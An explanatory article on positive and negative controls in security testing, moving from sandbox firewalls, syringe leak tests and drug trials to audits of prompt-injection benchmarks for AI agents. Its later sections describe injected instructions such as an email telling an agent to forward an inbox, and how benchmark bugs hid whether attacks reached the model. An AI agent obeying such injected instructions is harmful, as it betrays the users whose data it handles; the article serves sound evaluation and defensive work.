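# Positive controls in security tests

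## What a containment test claims and what an experimental control is

In security testing, a positive control is a run in which the failure that the test looks for must appear if the test works. Testers usually create one by deliberately weakening the system. Positive controls matter most when a test shows no failure, because that result can mean either that the system is safe or that the test could not have shown a failure.

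Security tests often examine software containment, which means limiting what a running program can read, change or contact. A sandbox is an environment that imposes such limits. Suppose a company uses a document converter written by someone else and wants to be sure it cannot reach the internet. An administrator runs the converter in a sandbox and adds a firewall rule that drops all outgoing traffic. The rule is the safeguard, the security measure under test. A connection from the sandbox to an outside machine is the bad outcome, the event the company hopes not to see.

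A test of this sandbox attempts what the sandbox is meant to prevent and records whether the attempt succeeds. The tester runs a short script where the converter would normally run. The script tries to connect to a server that the tester operates on the internet, and the tester then checks the server's log for a connection. The detector is whatever determines, from the evidence of a run, whether the bad outcome occurred. Here it is the log together with the person or program that reads it.

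These results carry very different weight. The company claims that nothing inside the sandbox can reach the internet, and a single connection refutes that claim, provided that the connection really came from the sandbox. An empty log is a null result, meaning that the tester did not observe the bad outcome. The firewall rule may have dropped the traffic. But the script may also have crashed on its first line because the sandbox lacked a library, the tester may have mistyped the server's address, or the server may have been down. In any of the last three cases, the log would have been empty even without the firewall rule.

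The tester can find out by running the same script in a copy of the sandbox without the firewall rule. The sandbox with the rule is the configuration under test, and the copy is the unsafe configuration. If the script now reaches the same server, the script runs, the address is right and the log records connections. If the log stays empty, the earlier null result was no evidence about the firewall. A successful positive control rules out a crashed script or a dead server, but it still leaves doubt because it covers only the attack the tester thought of trying.

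A containment test works only if an observation could contradict its claim. In *How to Design Computer Security Experiments* (2007), Peisert and Bishop point out that nobody can measure whether a piece of software "is secure". They prefer a claim such as that the software does not acquire a certain user's privileges without that user's password, which anyone can test by running the software with different inputs. "The sandboxed program cannot open a connection to an outside server" is testable in the same way.

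### Two meanings of "control"

The word "control" is ambiguous here because security engineers and experimental scientists use it for different things. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control* as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects an information system and its information. A firewall rule is a control in this sense. NIST also lists "safeguards" as a synonym, which avoids the ambiguity.

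In an experiment, a control is a comparison whose result the experimenter already knows. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2021), in *Conceptualizing experimental controls using the potential outcomes framework*, describe it as a deliberate set of conditions that encodes a scientific assumption. Their running example is a study of whether the caffeine in coffee raises blood pressure. The researchers could give some people a drug that is known to raise it. If the readings do not go up, the measurements are probably faulty. They could ask others to sit quietly, and those readings should stay the same on average. If they rise, something other than coffee is raising them, perhaps election results on the waiting room television.

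The people who drink decaffeinated coffee in this study are a control group, which is another kind of control. They supply the baseline for measuring the effect of caffeine, and nobody needs to know beforehand what their blood pressure will do. The drug and the quiet sitting are useful as controls because their effects on blood pressure are already known.

Peisert and Bishop's paper uses "control" in both senses. They discuss measuring how fast a computer worm spreads when particular controls, meaning safeguards, are in place, and they require an experiment to be "controlled", meaning that only one thing varies at a time.

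### Leaking packages

Makers of sterile drugs have the reverse containment problem, since they need to keep microbes out of a package for years. One way to check is a sterility test, which involves opening some packages and looking for microbes. FDA's *Container and Closure System Integrity Testing in Lieu of Sterility Testing* (2008), non-binding guidance from the US drug regulator, lists the weaknesses of this test. It finds only microbes that are alive at the time and able to grow in the chosen medium. A package with a hole in it will also pass if no microbes have entered yet.

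The FDA lets manufacturers replace the sterility test with a leak test when they monitor a product over its shelf life, but not when they check it before release. The leak test must be adequately validated, which requires scientific studies proving that it can detect a breach.

A Dutch hospital pharmacy's work on prefilled plastic syringes shows how to meet that condition. Larmené-Beld, Wijnsma and colleagues (2021), in *Science- and risk-based strategy to qualify prefillable autoclavable syringes*, put syringes in a closed vessel of blue dye, lowered the pressure for ten minutes and then restored it. If a syringe leaks, the pressure inside it falls with the pressure outside. When the outside pressure is restored, dye enters through the leak within half an hour. An inspector compares the contents with plain water, and any trace of blue means the syringe leaked.

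Each sequence included ten positive controls and ten negative controls alongside the syringes under test. For a positive control, the researchers pushed a hollow tube with a bore of 170 micrometres (about a sixth of a millimetre) through the rubber stopper. For a negative control, they used a solid metal wire of similar outer width. All of the syringes with tubes turned blue, and none of the negative controls or syringes under test did.

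An intact syringe would also have served as a negative control, but the wire is a better one because it checks whether piercing the stopper itself lets dye in around the edges. Unlike the tube in the positive control, the wire has no hole down the middle.

A positive control is a run in which the bad outcome, or a stand-in for it, must appear if the test works. A negative control is a run in which the bad outcome cannot occur, so any alarm is false. The syringe with a tube was the positive control. If it had stayed clear, the researchers would have had no reason to trust the clear syringes under test. They would also have had reason to doubt any blue they saw if the negative control, a syringe with a wire, had turned blue.

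A positive control can also be too coarse. Larmené-Beld and colleagues claimed only that their method detects leaks of 170 micrometres or more, since that was the width of the narrowest tube that gave a visible blue. *Impact of Container Closure on Drug Safety*, an American Pharmaceutical Review article on FDA's expectations, puts the smallest hole that lets microbes in at about 20 micrometres and says positive controls should be close to that size. It describes an application whose positive control, a vial with a 260-micrometre needle through its stopper, gave no assurance that the test could detect narrower leaks. By that standard, Larmené-Beld's control is rather coarse too, and a 50-micrometre hole might admit bacteria while leaving the water clear. Finer controls exist, such as the laser-drilled defect of about 5 micrometres used in the study *Guiding syringe selection for intravitreal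 injections*.

Other cases in the American Pharmaceutical Review article have close parallels in software. One applicant tested syringes but used a broken vial as the positive control. Pressure changes can shift a syringe's plunger, and a vial has no plunger, so the control had little bearing on the product. Another manufacturer tested vials of dried powder and inspected them without first dissolving the powder, so the inspection could miss dye that had leaked in and remained under the cap. The article also supports repeating controls in routine tests after the initial validation, because they confirm that staff carried out the method correctly that day.

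Neither kind of control detects a package that prevents leaks but can't be used, such as a syringe with its tip glued shut, which would do well in a leak test. In *Design Verification Testing for Prefilled Syringes*, Boltres, Laskina and Andrejko (2026), who work for a syringe manufacturer, tested one design for both leaks and ordinary use. In one leak test, none of 59 water-filled syringes showed droplets. The design also had to deliver at least 1.00 millilitre, and its needle cap had to come off with a pull of between 2 and 35 newtons. A cap that came off with less force might fall off by itself, and one that needed more might require excessive force from a nurse.

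This kind of run is a benign-use check, which shows that permitted actions still succeed. In the sandbox, the check is whether the converter can convert a document. If the administrator has restricted the sandbox so much that the converter cannot open its input file, the converter will not reach the internet, but the company will not have a working converter.

### Negative controls and negative tests

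A negative control for the sandbox is a run of the script without the connection attempt. The server's log should then stay empty. If it still shows a connection, the traffic came from another source, perhaps one of the automated scanners that constantly probe public servers. The tester then needs a better way to recognise the script's traffic, such as putting a random code word in its message.

A negative control is easily confused with what programmers call a "negative test", which checks that a system refuses forbidden or malformed input. Sending letters to a field that accepts only numbers is a negative test, and so is the original sandbox run, with its forbidden connection. A negative control contains no attack for the safeguard to refuse, so a team can have hundreds of negative tests without having any negative controls.

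### Reading the two results together

The run with the firewall rule on and the run with it off each have two possible results, which makes four combinations.

| | Rule off: connection arrives | Rule off: no connection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on: no connection | Evidence that the rule stops this attack | Inconclusive: no evidence about the rule |
| Rule on: connection arrives | The rule fails to stop this attack | An apparent escape that needs tracing, and a test that needs repair |

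Only one of the four outcomes supports the claim of safety, the one in which the connection arrives with the rule off but not with the rule on. The rule is then the natural explanation for the difference, because it is what changed. This result supports the claim only for this attack in this setup. How much it should raise anyone's confidence depends on how reliably the test shows an escape when one is possible.

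When no connection arrives in either run, the tester has learned nothing about the rule. This is the combination that misleads testers in practice. The log looks the same in both top cells of the table, so a tester who skips the unsafe run sees only an empty log and may report a pass.

A connection in both runs means that the attack works and the rule does not stop it. But a detector that always reports a connection would produce the same results, so the negative control is worth checking first.

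A connection with the rule on and none with it off is unexpected, but the tester should not discard the results, because one real escape refutes the claim whatever happened in the other run. The attack may succeed only occasionally, or the two copies may differ in something besides the rule. The safeguard may also have opened the route. If the administrator blocks direct traffic by sending everything through a filtering relay, the relay has its own internet access, and a program may be able to use it. The tester should trace the connection before repeating either run.

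### One variable at a time

All of these readings assume that the two runs differ only in the safeguard. If the tester also moved to a newer machine for the unsafe run, a connection in that run might be due to the machine. Peisert and Bishop's second requirement for security experiments, after falsifiability, is that an experiment should have exactly one variable or be separable into experiments that each vary one thing. They give the example of a vendor claiming that its intrusion detection system, a program that watches for signs of attack, catches 50% more attacks than a competitor's. They ask whether both products look for the same kinds of attack, run on identical operating systems, read data from the same places on the network and are tested on the same dataset, since a difference in any of these would add a second variable.

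They also ask whether catching more attacks brings more false alarms. A product can easily catch every attack by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. This is the reason to run negative controls and benign-use checks alongside the positive control.

Their third requirement is that others can reproduce the experiment, which they illustrate with a firewall test. The vendor first claims that only an extraordinarily skilled attacker could break in, which is unfalsifiable because the vendor can call any successful attacker extraordinarily skilled. The revised claim is that the firewall accepts well-formed traffic and handles malformed traffic as its manual describes. The tester keeps the vendor's default settings, sends a mixture of well-formed and malformed packets, and records the firewall's responses. The tester has to save both the packets and their timings, because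 if packets arrive faster than the firewall can process them, some may overwrite others in memory, and valid packets will then look malformed.

Peisert and Bishop do not ask for a run with the firewall's checks switched off, and they do not use the terms "positive control" and "negative control". They do write that a researcher must confirm that the experiment really tests the hypothesis, which is close to the idea, but they then discuss whether the input data resemble real traffic. Their firewall design partly makes up for the missing control. If the firewall logs each packet it discards, the log entry proves that the packet arrived. If it discards packets without logging them, the tester has no such evidence and would need the unsafe run with the checks off.

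They also recommend blinding. An experimenter checking whether an intrusion detection system has spotted certain attacks should not know which data contain them. In the sandbox test, then, whoever reads the server's log should not know which runs had the rule switched off.

Security researchers have been slow to make even ordinary side-by-side comparisons. Killourhy and Maxion, in *Should Security Researchers Experiment More and Draw More Inferences?* (2011), surveyed work on keystroke dynamics, which is the recognition of people by their typing rhythm. Of 80 papers in which a comparative experiment would have been appropriate, 43 contained one. The rest mostly leave readers to compare results from different datasets. Killourhy and Maxion show that such comparisons can be badly misleading, since one neural network had a false-alarm rate of 1.0% on one dataset and 85.9% on another. A tester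 makes the same kind of comparison by relying on the unsafe run from last year's report, which used a different machine and a different version of the script.

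## How much a null result proves with and without a positive control

A server log will be empty if the firewall rule worked, but also if the test script crashed. A tester can't tell which happened from the empty log alone, so there is reason to run a positive control.

1. If something in the setup prevents the bad outcome or hides it, the test gives a null result whether the configuration is safe or not.
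2. The null result looks the same in both cases, so the tester can't learn from it whether the setup could have given any other result.
3. An observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false gives no reason to believe the claim.

A null result is evidence of safety only to the extent that the tester has independent reason to think the test could have shown the bad outcome.

A tester often has more evidence than the null result, such as the firewall's own record of the packets it dropped, so the premise about what the tester can learn is the most open to challenge. But such a record doesn't undermine the argument, because it is the independent evidence about the setup that the argument requires.

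### The odds formula

The sensitivity of a test, *s*, is the probability that it shows the bad outcome when the configuration is unsafe. Suppose 200 companies each run the sandbox test once. The firewall rule works in 100 of the sandboxes and fails in the other 100, and nobody knows which are which. Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm, so all 100 safe sandboxes produce an empty log.

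If *s* is 0.9, the test exposes 90 of the 100 unsafe sandboxes and misses 10. There are then 110 empty logs, 100 of them from safe sandboxes, so a company with an empty log has a 91% chance of having a safe sandbox. If *s* is 0.5, there are 150 empty logs and the chance is 67%. If *s* is 0, all 200 companies get an empty log and the chance is 50%, the same as before the test.

The general rule is easier to write with odds, meaning the probability of "safe" divided by the probability of "unsafe". A safe configuration gives a null result with probability 1, and an unsafe one gives it with probability 1 − *s*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

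odds after a null result = odds before × 1 / (1 − *s*)

The multiplier is 1 when *s* is 0, 2 when *s* is 0.5 and 10 when *s* is 0.9. The tester's final odds also depend on the starting odds. A tester who gave the rule a 10% chance of working starts with odds of 1 to 9. A null result with *s* at 0.9 raises those odds to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

False alarms weaken a null result slightly. If a safe system sets off the alarm with probability *f*, the multiplier becomes (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*), which is 9 rather than 10 when *f* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.9. If *f* equals *s*, the multiplier is 1, because the alarm goes off equally often for safe and unsafe systems.

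A positive control gives evidence about *s*. One successful unsafe run shows that the test can detect that attack at least some of the time, but estimating *s* takes more runs.

### Repeating a broken test

A tester who doubts a single run can repeat it. If each run independently misses an unsafe configuration with probability 1 − *s*, then all *n* runs miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. With *s* at 0.5, ten empty logs would then multiply the odds that the configuration is safe by 1,024.

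This works only if each run has a fresh chance of success. If the tester mistyped the server's address, all ten runs will try the same wrong address. Let *q* be the probability that the setup is broken in a way that always gives a null result. An unsafe sandbox can then produce *n* empty logs because the setup is broken, which has probability *q*, or because a working setup missed every time, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)^*n*. The multiplier is

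1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)^*n*)

As *n* grows, the multiplier approaches 1/*q* but never exceeds it. The table gives the probability that the sandbox is safe, assuming even prior odds and *s* = 0.5 in a working setup.

| Empty logs | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 83% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 83% |

With a 20% chance of a broken setup (*q* = 0.2), going from ten runs to a hundred adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. A passed positive control helps much more. If it cuts *q* to 0.01, the same ten empty logs give 99%.

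A control can cut *q* that far only if it is about 25 times more likely to pass in a working setup than in a broken one. If a working setup always passes, a broken one must pass no more than about 4% of the time. A broken setup can pass if the fault affects only the run with the firewall rule on, for example because the server went down between the two runs.

A long series of empty logs should also make the tester more suspicious of the setup. In the example with *q* at 0.2, ten empty logs raise the probability that the setup is broken from 20% to 33%. They almost rule out a working setup with an unsafe sandbox, which makes the remaining possibilities, including a broken setup, more likely.

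*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same ceiling in cryptography. Encryption software often needs large prime numbers, and it can check a candidate with the Rabin-Miller test. Each round of the test rejects a non-prime at least 75% of the time, so *k* rounds let one through with probability at most 4^−*k*. Designers add rounds until this figure falls to about 2^−128. But a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and turn the test into one that accepts every odd number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of such a flip at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. That is more than 2^80 times the designers' target, and extra rounds don't reduce it.

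Sometimes more agreement lowers confidence. Gunn and colleagues consider police identity parades, 1% of which are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. In a properly run parade, only about half of witnesses recognise a guilty suspect, so a long series of unanimous witnesses suggests a badly run parade. Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks below 95% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls. Confidence in the sandbox levels off but doesn't fall, because a safe sandbox gives an empty log every time, whether or not the setup works.

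More data doesn't fix a flawed design in medicine either. Hunter and colleagues discuss a 2013 meta-analysis in which overweight people had lower mortality than people of normal or low weight. The thinner group included many smokers, elderly people and chronically ill people. A larger study with the same selection criteria would have had the same flaw. Hunter and colleagues suggest comparing deaths in road accidents, which weight should not affect. A difference there could have shown that the groups were not comparable.

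### No escapes in 20 runs

The odds formula treats a configuration as either safe or unsafe. Some attacks succeed only occasionally, for instance because they depend on precise timing. The tester may then want to know how often an escape could still happen.

Suppose the tester makes 20 runs and sees no escape. If the true chance of an escape is *p* per run, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^20, which equals 5% when *p* is 13.9%. Any higher rate would make 20 clean runs less than 5% likely, so the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is about 14%. That is a high rate for a security failure, because an attacker with a 14% chance per attempt would have a 95% chance of escaping at least once in 20 attempts.

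Surgeons use a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends taking 3/*n* as the upper limit when none of *n* patients has had a complication, provided *n* is above 30. By this rule, a tester needs about 300 clean runs to lower the limit to 1%.

A report should state which kind of limit it gives. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, a page from a statistics program's manual, explains that the program's "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence when there are no events. For 20 runs with no events, the upper limit is then 17% rather than 14%.

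Adding these limits together can overstate the total risk. Suppose the tester tries five routes out of the sandbox 20 times each and never gets out. The five limits of 14% add up to 70%. But if the routes succeed or fail independently, the limit on the chance that at least one works when each is tried once is still 14%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

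These limits assume that the runs are independent, that the chance of escape is the same each time and that the detector catches every escape. If the firewall always treats identical connections the same way, 20 runs of the same script amount to one observation. If the detector catches only half of all escapes, the 14% limit applies only to detected escapes, and the real rate could be as high as 28%. If it catches none, the 20 runs set no limit. The calculation accounts only for chance in a working test, so a tester still needs other evidence that the test works.

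### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators face the same problem. If patients on a new drug do no better than patients on a placebo, the drug may be ineffective, or the trial may have been unable to show its effect. The international guideline ICH E10, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), uses the term "assay sensitivity" for the ability such a trial may lack, which is the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

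The problem is most serious when the drug company hopes to find no difference. In a non-inferiority trial, some patients take a new drug and others take an established one, and the company tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. But if the established drug had no effect in the trial, perhaps because patients skipped doses or would have recovered anyway, a useless new drug will look just as good.

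Trials can miss the effects of even established drugs. According to the guideline, drugs considered effective for many conditions, including depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies, cannot regularly outperform a placebo in well-controlled trials. A trial of an antibiotic is much less likely to miss an effect, because many infections are cured far more often with treatment than without it.

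One remedy is a three-arm trial, in which patients receive the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effective drug, so a poor result for the new drug is evidence against it. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new one. The established drug is a positive control, like the sandbox without its firewall rule.

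Trials of side effects are an even closer match to security tests, since the company hopes to see no harm. Suppose a company wants to show that its drug does not cause drowsiness, and its trial finds equal rates with the drug and the placebo. That result means little unless the trial would have revealed any drowsiness the drug caused. The FDA guideline says such a trial should ordinarily include a drug that does cause the side effect.

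The guideline also points out that companies have less incentive to be careful in a trial meant to show no difference than in one meant to show a difference, because some kinds of carelessness tend to hide differences. They still have some reason to be careful, since imprecise measurements make non-inferiority harder to demonstrate. A firewall vendor testing its own product has a similar conflict of interest, because a bug in the attack script makes the firewall look good. Requiring the vendor to show that the script succeeds with the firewall rule off gives it a reason to find the bug.

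### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built a general theory of evidence on the same idea. Its weakest form, in her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), is that people have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it could be false. If a method was practically guaranteed to produce data that agree with the claim, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

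One of her examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University that used a computer model to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. The researchers were supposed to check the model on data they had not used to build it. But according to a student who raised concerns, they removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best, which made good agreement almost certain. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the two sets of data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

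Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, restates a stronger requirement. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would have done worse on the test if it were false. In the sandbox test, that probability is *s*.

The odds formula gives the probability that a configuration is safe, whereas Mayo wants to know how thoroughly someone has tested a claim. A claim can be probable without being well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they regarded its existence as well tested, around 2012. Similarly, an administrator who is 99% sure of a firewall rule will still be 99% sure after a test with *s* at 0, even though the test provided no evidence. The multiplier is the useful quantity in a tester's report, since readers can supply their own starting odds.

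The multiplier is a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses. In her paper, Mayo criticizes tests based on Bayes factors, and two of her objections apply to the sandbox.

One objection is that the two hypotheses may leave out other possibilities. Suppose someone compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black" and then sees one white swan. That swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the Bayes factor in favour of the first is infinite, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90% rather than 30%.

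A tester makes the same mistake by comparing only "the rule works" with "the rule is missing". Suppose the rule blocks traffic under IPv4, the older internet addressing system, but not under the newer IPv6. A script that uses only IPv4 would very likely expose a missing rule but could not expose this gap. Running the script with no rule in place therefore shows only that it can detect a missing rule. The value of *s* for "unsafe" in general is an average over all such faults, each weighted by its probability.

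Mayo (2022) argues in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* that a test is severe only with respect to a particular claim. For example, an empty log can be strong evidence that the rule blocks this script but weak evidence that nothing in the sandbox can reach the internet.

Her other objection is that Bayes factors can leave out how a researcher selected the data. Suppose a tester keeps adjusting and rerunning the script until the log is empty, then reports only the last run. This procedure is almost certain to end with an empty log even if the sandbox is unsafe. The relevant *s* describes the whole procedure, including the choice of what to report, so it is close to 0 however good the script is. A careful Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by considering the probability of the report instead of the probability of the last run.

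### Does a null result without a control prove nothing?

The claim that a null result without a positive control "proves nothing" is literally true only when *s* is exactly 0. When *s* is 0.5, a null result doubles the odds of safety whether or not anyone has run a control, because a control provides evidence about *s* but doesn't change what *s* was in the original run.

A null result can still be weak evidence of safety when *s* is unknown, whereas it is no evidence when *s* is known to be 0. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the setup is completely broken, and that *s* is 0.9 otherwise. The overall sensitivity is then 0.45, and one null result raises the probability of safety from 50% to about 65%.

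The slogan is more reasonable as a comment on reports. A reader who has no information about *s* can't tell whether a null result should multiply the odds by 1 or by 100. The tester may have good reasons for confidence, but the reader can't use them if the report leaves them out. It would be more accurate to say that readers can't tell from such a report how much the null result proves.

A more serious objection is that testers can get evidence about *s* without a positive control. They could read the script and the network settings and work out that the connection would succeed without the rule. They could confirm separately that the server is up, the address is right and the script runs to the end. Or they could point out that the same test detected a real escape last month. Each of these can raise *s* or lower *q*, so it would be wrong to demand a positive control in every case.

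The ICH guideline allows a company to infer a new trial's assay sensitivity from past trials that regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, but only if the new trial closely resembles the old ones in design. The company must also check afterwards that the patients and treatments were similar in practice. Past results may lose their relevance if standards of diagnosis or treatment have changed.

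The same conditions are hard to meet in software, where an update can change the network settings overnight, so a detection last month doesn't show that the setup works now. A tester who reads the code may still be wrong about the part of the setup that is broken. Checking each part separately also leaves more doubt than it seems to. If a test has four links, and the tester is independently 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is broken is still 19%. That is close to the *q* of 0.2 that held the earlier example at 83%. A positive control tests all four links together, along with any that the tester forgot to list.

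A positive control also relies on two systems being similar, since the tester runs the attack on a weakened copy and draws a conclusion about the original. But a copy made the same day, with one rule changed, is usually much closer to the configuration under test than last month's system was. An earlier success may be enough evidence for a simple script on a machine that hasn't changed since. It is much less convincing for an attack that depends on timing, which may succeed one day and fail the next, just as an effective antidepressant may beat a placebo in one trial and not in another.

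## How a test setup can make the bad outcome impossible

A test setup can break at any point between the attack and the report. Six conditions must hold for a sandbox escape to appear in a tester's report.

1. The attack arrives. If the tester copied the script into the wrong folder, the sandbox has nothing to run.
2. The target is reachable and working. The sandbox must have started, and the outside server must be up.
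3. The attacker acts. The script has to get as far as the line that opens the connection.
4. The effect is possible. If the office router blocks all outgoing traffic anyway, the connection will fail whatever the firewall rule does.
5. Something records the evidence. The server must log the connection and keep the log until the tester reads it.
6. The detector scores the evidence correctly. A program that searches the log for the wrong code word will miss a real escape.

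The tester sees the same empty log whichever condition fails. The firewall rule is supposed to break the fourth condition and leave the other five alone. Other safeguards break a different condition, such as an email filter that stops an attack from arriving. A null result is evidence that a safeguard works only if that safeguard is what stopped the attack.

### Attacks that never arrive

Several well-documented examples come from tests of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as an email account or a database. A common attack on them is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. An email might tell the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the bad outcome is that the agent obeys. Testers usually run many attacks and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that the detector scores as successful.

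*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a set of prompt-injection tests. The test program inserted the malicious text only if a field called "data source" matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and gave no error. Nobody had restricted the scenarios to those four phrases, so 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. Those 39 scenarios still ran and counted as attacks. Even if the other four attacks had all succeeded, an accurate detector would have reported a success rate of 9%.

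A test can record whether an attack reached the model separately from whether it succeeded. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of prompt-injection attacks. By one of its two scoring methods, 68.4% of the runs ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the malicious content reached the model but achieved no part of the attacker's goal. However, the main table of outcomes puts all the unsuccessful runs, 92.4% of the total, in a single row labelled "Failure / not reached", which doesn't distinguish an agent that resisted the attack from one that never received it. The separate figures suggest that most attacks did reach the model. If every refusal was a response to an attack, only about 2.4% of the runs are left in which the attack may not have reached it.

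### Rejected requests in Agent Security Bench

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found a more serious problem with Agent Security Bench (ASB), a widely studied set of tests for AI agents. They examined 400 of its cases. In each one, an agent has a job, such as financial analyst, and two ordinary tools for doing it. The test adds a third tool that belongs to the attacker, along with an injected instruction to use it. If the agent calls this tool, the tool returns a text stating the attacker's goal. The scorer records a 1 if that text appears in the transcript and a 0 if it does not.

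In four ASB runs, the attack success rate was 0% because no request reached a model. ASB opens each conversation with two system messages, which give the model general instructions. Some models' chat templates, the code that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, accept only one system message. The templates for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B rejected the second message, so all 400 requests in each run failed.

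Bounite and Iklassov had mistakenly launched these runs without a change to the software that merges the two messages. They had meant to test a defence called delimiters, which puts markers around the user's task so that the agent can tell it apart from other text. The results seemed to show that delimiters had stopped every attack. When they repeated the runs with the change in place, delimiters lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-9B from about 20% to about 12%.

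The error comes from having only two verdicts. A score of 1 requires evidence that the attack worked, but 0 is the default, so a blank transcript gets the same score as one in which the agent read the malicious instruction and ignored it. Making 1 the default wouldn't help, because every crash would then count as a successful attack. Runs that measured nothing need a third verdict, which Bounite and Iklassov add.

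Partial failures are easier to miss than a run in which all 400 requests fail. The template of another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, rejected 4 of the 400 cases without delimiters, but 71 in one run with them and 64 in another. ASB scored the rejected cases as failed attacks and reported a success rate of 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without, so the defence seemed to make no difference. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the success rate was 35.6% with delimiters and 30.3% without, so the delimiters appear to have helped the attacks, an effect the rejections had hidden.

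That comparison covers only the cases that got through, and the rejected ones may have been different. In the run with 71 rejections, 120 attacks succeeded. The success rate over all 400 cases would have been 30.0% if none of the 71 rejected attacks had worked and 47.8% if all of them had. Delimiters could still be neutral for this model, but only if almost none of the rejected attacks would have succeeded.

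ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for four partial runs through one company's online service, although all 464 cases had ended in errors. The test software also crashed 54 times on another model, and each crash counted as a failed attack. Some transcripts don't show that a run was cut short, so even a scorer with a third verdict besides success and failure would miss those runs.

Nobody in these examples was trying to cheat, but a defence that breaks the agent's software can score better in a test than one that works. Bounite and Iklassov point out that the developer of a defence benefits if the defence makes the server reject requests.

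### Attackers that do nothing

An attack can also reach a working target and then stall. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) reports such a case with NeuroSploit, a tool dos Santos develops that sends AI agents to look for weaknesses in websites. He ran it against a public practice site known to contain SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the site's database through ordinary input. The tool scheduled 245 agents and reported no confirmed findings, although it had reported 27 on a similar practice site.

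The tool confirms SQL injection only if an agent shows a repeatable difference between the site's responses to a normal request and to an attack. On the first site, the runs ended while the agents were still observing, before any had produced such a comparison. Dos Santos presents the miss as a consequence of the strict evidence rule, which avoids false findings but loses some true ones. That is partly fair, since a looser rule might have let an agent report a suspicion. But the rule had no comparison to reject, so the more immediate problem is that the agents stopped too early. He could recognise the miss because the flaw was already known, but on a client's website the same report would have looked like evidence that the site was secure.

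The attacker in a prompt-injection test needs the agent to call a tool, so an agent that calls no tools is safe from the attack but also useless. Bounite and Iklassov checked how often the agent made no tool calls in attacks that succeeded without a defence but failed with one. They looked at delimiters and at instructional prevention, which wraps a warning around the user's task. In the four comparisons where a defence lowered the success rate by enough to pass their strict test, the agent made no tool calls in 35% to 69% of the attacks that the defence appeared to stop.

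The success rate is the share of cases in which the agent calls any tool, multiplied by the success rate among those cases. Separating the two shows where the improvement came from.

| Agent and defence | Cases with a tool call | Attack success in those cases | Overall attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, no defence | 94.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 40.8% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
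| Qwen3.5-9B, no defence | 80.8% | 24.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 44.2% | 26.0% | 11.5% |

Delimiters had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B when it used its tools. The whole reduction came from the agent using its tools less. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the warning also had an effect beyond making the agent less active. Reduced activity alone would have lowered the overall rate to about 13%, but it fell to about 5%. Many of the agent's remaining responses were written plans instead of tool calls.

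Bounite and Iklassov count these cases as failed attacks, rather than as runs that measured nothing, because the agent received the task and did not do what the attacker wanted. That is reasonable for a claim that the attack rarely succeeds against the defended agent, but it doesn't support the claim that the defence teaches an agent to ignore malicious instructions while it works.

A benign-use check would often reveal the difference. With instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.0% of its ordinary tasks, down from 50.5%. But Mistral-Nemo-12B completed only 2.3% of its tasks with or without the defence. Although its tool calls dropped by more than half, its task success was already too low for a fall to reveal the problem.

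The order of a list can affect whether an agent acts on an attack. ASB stores tool names in a structure whose order depends on the hash seed, a number that Python normally sets at random each time the program starts. In one case, where Llama-3.1-8B played a psychological counsellor, the attack failed with one seed and succeeded with another, although the task, the tools and the malicious instruction were the same. In total, 59 of the 400 verdicts differed between these two seeds. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server gave the same 400 verdicts, so a tester who kept the seed fixed would never have noticed that the order mattered.

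Sorting the list of tools removes the randomness, but the order still affects the results. All of ASB's attacker tools have names that begin with a capital letter, while the ordinary tools have lowercase names. Computers usually sort capitals first, which puts the attacker's tool at the top. In this order, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, compared with 118 when the order was reversed.

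### Rules that apply to nothing

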